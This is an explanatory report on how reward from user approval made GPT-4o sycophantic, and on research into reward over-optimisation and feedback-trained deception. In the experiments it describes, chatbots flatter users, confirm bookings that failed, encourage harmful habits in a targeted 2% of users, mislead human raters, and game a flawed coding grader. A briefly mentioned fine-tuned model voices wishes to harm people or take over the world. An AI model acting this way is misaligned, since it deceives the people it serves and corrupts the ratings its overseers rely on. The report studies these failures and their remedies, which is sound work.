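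By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Leaked copies of the system prompt show that OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be honest and avoid "sycophantic flattery". Willison at first thought the old instruction had caused the model's flattery, but added a correction after OpenAI ruled this out. The new instruction was a temporary measure until OpenAI restored the older model.

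OpenAI's two reports differ somewhat in emphasis. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training. The second attributes it to the combination of changes and describes the reward based on those ratings as an addition. Neither report gives the weight of the new reward or the results of training without it, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

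### How a second reward reverses the order

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give either a frank answer or a flattering one. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The primary reward is 0.8 for the frank answer and 0.5 for the flattering one. The approval reward, which predicts a thumbs-up, is 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. Training maximises

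total reward = primary reward + w × approval reward

where w is the weight of users' approval. The frank answer leads by 0.3 on the primary reward and trails by 0.5 on approval, so the flattering answer overtakes it when w exceeds 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The table also shows how often the trained model would flatter, using the exact solution for RLHF with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time.

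| Weight w | Total reward, frank | Total reward, flattering | Share of flattering answers | Average primary reward | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 27% | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The primary reward's scores for the two answers stay the same, but its influence falls relative to approval. Flattery becomes more common well before the order of the two answers reverses.

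The example also shows how changes that pass tests individually can fail when combined. If two changes each raise w by 0.4, the frank answer still wins when OpenAI tests either one alone, but the flattering answer wins when OpenAI combines them. A company that measured only approval would see steady improvement, from 0.42 to 0.77.

### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made this research part of its launch process.

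Failing the safety tests could block a launch, but the tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, as well as high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A model could pass all of them and still encourage a well-meaning person to leave a job on impulse.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model, but the test was hardly an independent check, because OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. Cursor's A/B test of Composer has a similar weakness.

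In the last check, expert testers inside the company talked with the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' vague unease hinted at a problem that the offline tests and the A/B test had missed.

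### Reward over-optimisation

In the example, measured approval rises while the quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

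They did this by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and falls back to 0.8 at d = 4. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall, but at larger divergences.

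Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better results. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, although this may depend on the training settings.

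Over-optimisation also affects DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem.

How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much preference data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

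√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors. Extra data helps slowly: by this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that the data sets on the gain by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, the peak gain followed the predicted dependence on M closely. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

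In all these gold-standard experiments, the labels come from the measure the researchers treat as true quality, sometimes with random errors added. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out cases where people's labels differ from what they really want. GPT-4o's flattery was probably such a case. A reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would still score flattery higher if users preferred it, and more ratings would not correct this.

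Frequent retraining has the same limit. Gao and colleagues estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh labels in k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Fresh labels correct a reward model's errors in predicting what raters will choose, but they can't correct errors in the raters' own judgment.

### Whether people prefer agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found early evidence that raters favour agreement. They labelled the features of answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference comparisons, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even with truthfulness and other qualities held constant.

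Later measurements suggest a smaller and less uniform bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues that found more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, but the differences were small. Its own analysis of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable preference for agreement when the user is right.

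Even a modest bias can matter once training optimises for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the base model's answers that agree with it. RLHF changes this share by

p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers, M_correct is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common only if M_agree is larger than M_correct. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the model already corrects the user almost every time. In the business-plan example with w = 0.8, training raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 73%. If the share started at 1%, the same rewards would raise it to only 2.7%.

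Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-reward answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. RLHF can therefore also reduce sycophancy if correcting the user earns a higher reward than agreeing.

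They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are a particularly risky source of rewards, since they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training and found that sycophancy arose mainly in pretraining and SFT, rather than in preference training. These models learned from prepared pairs of answers, not live users' ratings, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. But it weakens the assumption that the thumbs ratings were the whole cause, because each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training.

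### OpenAI's changes and later tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an optional trial phase for interested users, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. In its first report, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in its use of feedback.

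When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Shapira and colleagues prove that a similar remedy, a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief, is the smallest change that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy. In the example with w = 0.8, a penalty of 0.1 on the flattering answer would bring its share back to 50%. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

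On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less among paying users. The result from real conversations is more convincing, although OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, some of the measured improvement may reflect sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

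Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for advice about their lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

Anthropic then built artificial relationship conversations that imitated this pushback, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. On relationship questions, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this drop came from the new training data. Correction can also go too far. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly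 more answers that are unduly discouraging or moralising.

An independent test found more mixed results for Sonnet 5. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral cases. After a model gave its verdict, the user added one line of pushback and asked for the verdict again. Huang and Zhang repeated each conversation without that line and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict when the pushback was included. The table shows this difference in percentage points for four of the models.

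| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Sonnet 5 resisted a mild dispute better than Sonnet 4.6 but gave in to a stated opinion far more often. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. Anthropic's claim may still be correct, since its classifier also covers praise and frankness, and a changed verdict on a moral question isn't always flattery. But a single sycophancy score can hide a change for the worse. The effects of both kinds of pressure were also nearly 40 points larger on cases where a model's answers were divided than on cases where it always gave the same verdict.

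Newer models are not always less sycophantic, either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

### A specialist trained on approval

Sycophancy also occurs in answers to professional questions. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four general models about a measure in dementia care that risked deceiving patients, and scored the answers from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether they mentioned the deception and offered alternatives. The prompt had five versions with different degrees of social pressure. Between the first version and the last, which applied the most pressure, GPT-5's average score fell from 7.0 to 4.0 and Mistral Large's fell from 6.0 to 0.2. Both models could evidently identify the relevant concerns, but they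 left many of them out when the user seemed committed to the plan.

Training a medical or legal model on its users' approval could make this worse. People consult a specialist because they can't judge the matter themselves, so a patient may well give a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer that a physician would mark down. The remedy in the two-reward example is to keep enough weight on a reward that doesn't depend on the user, such as a physician's rubric or a program's tests, and to recheck the balance whenever developers combine several changes.

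A smaller company would also be less likely to notice the problem after release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and their reactions helped OpenAI recognise the flattery within two days. The developer of a specialist product with a few thousand users might take months, especially if the model flattered only some of them, as models have learned to do in experiments with simulated users. That developer would need to test for sycophancy before release, using several kinds of pressure and questions from the field.

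Ratings can still be useful if they don't serve directly as the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which trains conversational models in a live product, found that predicted thumbs-ups agreed well with its main reward model in comparisons between versions of the model. But the predictions were unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common, and rarely gave one for a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer. After a failed experiment, *CharacterFlywheel* used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. This reduces the pressure towards flattery but doesn't remove it, because picking the highest-scoring answers can amplify the same bias, as Shapira and colleagues show in their analysis of best-of-n sampling.

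## Experiments in which models learned to mislead the people rating them

Besides flattering users, a chatbot can earn good ratings by hiding a failure or encouraging a plan that the user will later regret. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on users' ratings could teach a model to do this without anyone intending it (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

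### Training on simulated users

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the team used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the chatbot on both with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

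Training on only the conversations users liked most and least can make a rare behaviour common very quickly. From a batch of 160 conversations, the method picks ten good examples and ten bad ones. Suppose the chatbot glosses over a problem in five of the 160, and users like those five best. They make up 3% of the batch but half of the good examples, so the next version will gloss over problems more often. This may be why harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all the situations.

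### What the chatbot learned

The experiment had four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit such as gambling or heavy drinking, and rated it highly if it supported them in continuing. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit. In the second, users asked political questions that revealed their own views, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

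In the third setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

The booking setting shows how a model can learn to deceive even a careful rater. Suppose a user asks the chatbot for three theatre tickets. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error because the database is down. The user sees the chatbot's messages but not the tool call, so a false confirmation looks exactly like a true one. The user gives a rating long before discovering the problem at the theatre. If users give a confirmation 9 out of 10 and a report of an error 3, training makes the false confirmation more likely.

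The trained chatbot often confirmed bookings that had failed. At other times it acted as if it had never called the tool, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It sometimes carried over between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on the risky decisions also lied about bookings.

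### When only 2% of users are easily influenced

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed group of users. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. Some profiles described people who were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. The others described independent people, who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

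A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose encouragement earns 1 from an easily influenced user and −1 from anyone else, while sound advice earns 0. Encouraging everybody would earn 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96 on average. But suppose some phrase appears in the profiles of all the easily influenced users and 1% of the others. Among users with that phrase, the easily influenced make up

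0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 67%

Encouraging only these users earns 0.67 − 0.33, or 0.34 on average. The chatbot gets the highest reward by treating the two groups differently.

The phrase doesn't have to be about gullibility. In one version, half the users were easily influenced, and the profiles differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target them even faster. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it used the rest of the conversation to tell the groups apart. It made more mistakes this way, behaving harmfully with 75% of the easily influenced users and 20% of the others.

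Such targeting barely shows in average behaviour. If the chatbot always gives harmful advice to 2% of users and never to the rest, a random sample of 200 conversations will contain about four bad ones. Standard tests may contain none, because their questions don't include the cue. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests, in which a user suggests an answer to a quiz question or gives an opinion of a poem or argument. They also used a toxicity test, in which the model completes sentences. Even the chatbots trained entirely on easily influenced users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the users in training were easily influenced, the difference disappeared.

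Reading the therapy chatbot's reasoning did not make the problem easy to spot either. When the team asked it to reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The evidence is a set of selected examples from a prompt that pushed the chatbot hard to explain its motives, so it doesn't show how often other models would do the same.

### Safety data and judge models

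As a first remedy, the team tried a form of replay, mixing public safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly. Its scores on the standard tests improved, however, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy was working. The safety data probably taught the chatbot how to answer ordinary test questions without changing what it did when it recognised an easily influenced user.

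The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. The team tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though its input included the tool's error and its instructions stated that hiding an error was deception. This may be because raising doubts about a trip can look like ordinary advice. In the therapy and political settings, the judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the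 borderline ones that remained.

### Whether simulated ratings are good evidence

Simulated users rated these conversations, and their instructions told them what to prefer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with risky decisions was unrealistic, because harmful choices led to higher ratings, and that real booking tools don't fail every time. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. They also argue that it could emerge even if only a small minority of real users rated answers this way. Testing the idea on real users would be expensive and could be unethical.

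The 2% result is a good answer to doubts about how many users are easily influenced, but a weaker one to doubts about how clear the training signal would be. The simulation could rate every conversation and gave each group consistent preferences, whereas real users rarely leave ratings and are often inconsistent.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to judge the results. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct judgements and did not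 know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

RLHF raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The table shows how often raters approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often they misjudged answers overall.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF | All misjudgements, before → after RLHF |
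|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

On the passage questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so a program that handled easy inputs could earn the reward and also satisfy the raters. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. Raters spent slightly longer on its programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes.

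When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### The dispute over the passage questions

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may have produced much of this effect. They found that the reward models never saw the passage, while the language model saw only its opening. By their estimate, the opening did not contain enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

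They reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the whole passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They then cut the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy fell to near chance, but the hacking did not return. The original result therefore depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human raters.

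The original team replied that they had left the passage out deliberately, because a busy rater can't check a long document either. Some real feedback is like this, but a developer would normally try to give a reward model the information it needs. Carroll was also a lead researcher on the simulated-user study, which had cited the work with real raters as support. That support is now weaker, at least for the passage questions. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short.

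### Later evidence from real users

Meta trained a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, on real users' reactions (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users could attach a heart emoji to messages from Meta's chatbot, though only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its scores with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart reward a small weight increased the number of hearts by 9.7%, and giving it a larger weight increased the number by 28%.

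The model also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often left a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This reward hack was as easy to see as Cursor's, but the training also did less visible damage. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

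The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so by itself it would do little to discourage a false booking confirmation. Han and colleagues relied on the other rewards to counter these weaknesses and did not test whether the trained model deceived users.

Real users sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to search more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated for any that could distort people's beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

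The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values on the chatbot's advice, which they often seemed to regret. People seem to mark down harm only when they notice it, and the booking chatbot exploited this weakness. However, we can't tell from the ratings how the same users would have rated a better answer. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers was also more neutral than the raw ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select answers to 360 artificial prompts, it did not greatly change the share of disempowering answers.

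Later training experiments had similar results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to over 80%, but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used KTO with simulated users and varied the share who were biased. When nearly 40% were biased, Qwen2.5-7B became substantially less honest on a general deception test. This is compatible with the 2% result, because a general test measures whether dishonesty has spread to unrelated questions and would probably miss behaviour aimed at a few users.

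All these training experiments used models much weaker than those now on sale. A stronger model might be better at hiding a failed booking, but it might also have fewer failures to hide.

### Which errors more feedback corrects

Whether a developer can solve the problem of unreliable ratings by collecting more of them depends on why the ratings are wrong.

| Error | Example | Effect of more ratings of the same kind | More useful remedy |
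|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistake | A user taps the wrong thumb | The error averages out | More ratings |
| Shared bias | Users prefer answers that agree with them | The error remains | Raters with no stake in the answer |
| Missing information | Users can't see that a booking failed | The error remains | Showing raters the tool's output |
| Short-sightedness | Users rate advice before following it | The error remains | Asking again later |
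| Bad faith | A group gives false answers high ratings | It depends on the attackers' share | Limits on each account's influence and separate fact-checking |

Suppose each rating equals the true quality of an answer, plus a bias of 0.2 that all users share, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The random error in the average of n ratings is typically about 1/√n, so it falls from 0.1 with 100 ratings to 0.01 with 10,000. The shared bias stays at 0.2, so collecting more ratings makes the developer more confident in an average that is still too high.

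Random mistakes in comparisons do less damage. If 90% of careful raters prefer answer A, and a random 30% of all choices are reversed, A still wins 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7, but the better answer stays ahead, and more comparisons make that order clearer.

A bias that affects only a few users would also barely change the average. But a model that can recognise those users doesn't have to please the average user, as the 2% experiment shows. A developer would need to examine the model's answers to different groups, using conversations like those in the training data.

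Short-sightedness is harder to correct because later feedback is scarce and has many causes. *CharacterFlywheel* predicts whether a user will continue the conversation within 10 minutes, which is a poor measure of whether the conversation helped them. Han and colleagues looked further ahead and found that, among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people can also return to a chatbot that gives bad advice, so continued use is only a partial check.

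Feedback given in bad faith differs from the other errors because the people giving it can adapt. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback could spread false information into a model's answers to other users. The attackers needed no special access and could only rate the model's existing answers. Such an attack would be easiest on obscure subjects or, at Cursor, on rare programming tasks. Williams and colleagues add that a user's feedback could accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a profile similar to the user's.

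## How training on one narrow behaviour changed others

The therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to treat a few users differently from everyone else. But training can also spread a behaviour beyond the situation where developers rewarded it. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a harmless example. More seriously, models trained to give bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, have gone on to recommend crimes.

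### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities. The system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded the model for answering in this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains what else that reward encouraged.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model sounded overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. Both words became more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked for the source. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

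OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without either word. The reward was meant to favour playful language, which evidently included creature metaphors.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of all mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

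This pattern could arise because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If training adds 1.1 to the score of "goblin" whatever the prompt, the word becomes about three times as likely everywhere, as long as it stays rare. With invented numbers, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise from 4% to 12% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. Training could have raised the score only after the Nerdy prompt, but the Nerdy reward did not penalise goblins elsewhere.

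### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop led the model to mention goblins more often. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model wrote more answers that mentioned them during training. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and training on some of these answers made the habit stronger.

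Suppose 5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples are answers given under the Nerdy prompt, and 10% of those mention a goblin, compared with 0.1% of the other examples. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.6%, six times the rate in the other examples. If the Nerdy prompt has been removed from the examples, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT. The same habit included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.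 As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports.

The reward's higher scores for responses mentioning goblins are well documented, but the loop's importance is less certain. OpenAI found the words in the SFT data but reported no comparison with a model trained without those examples. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers don't have to rely on this kind of investigation.

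Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to find, because a developer can search for the word. If the reward used to train a medical assistant slightly favoured overconfident answers, that habit could pass into later models in the same way, and a developer couldn't find it by searching for a keyword.

### When a habit stays with its prompt

The goblins prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, to test when a habit spreads beyond the system prompt under which a model learned it. They fine-tuned 120 versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each version learned one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under one of 15 system prompts. The team then tried other prompts and calculated

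narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

When Llama learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 60.1% of its answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts, a difference of only 9.6 points. When it learned the habit under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which resembles OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the difference was 61.9 points, so the habit hardly spread to other prompts.

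Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a model has a default persona, meaning how it behaves without special instructions, that influences its behaviour under every prompt. They compared the model's internal activity under each training prompt with its activity when it had no system prompt. The more similar the two were before training, the more widely the behaviour tended to spread afterwards, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins roughly fit this account, since they spread beyond the Nerdy personality but remained 78 times rarer outside it.

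The order of training also mattered. When a model had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt, training it again under a special prompt made the habit spread almost completely, and narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. This suggests that ordinary SFT examples with goblins in them could make a later Nerdy reward affect all of a model's answers. But Zhao and colleagues taught small models the habit directly through examples, while OpenAI's models learned it from a reward.

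The team also found a way to confine a habit. They added a second term to the training loss:

task loss + KL(original model ‖ new model), measured without a system prompt

The KL divergence penalises changes in the model's default behaviour but not changes under the training prompt. In Llama, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

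A similar penalty worked in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted an answer if a test function written by the model ran without an error, so the model could pass by writing a test that checked nothing. After training without the penalty, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, compared with 45.4% without it and 38.0% before training. A conventional KL penalty on the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. These accuracies varied by several points between runs, so the drop in cheating is much better established than the differences in accuracy.

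### Bad advice about one subject

In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow behaviour can also make it behave harmfully in other areas, in work later published in Nature. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not do this. They called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

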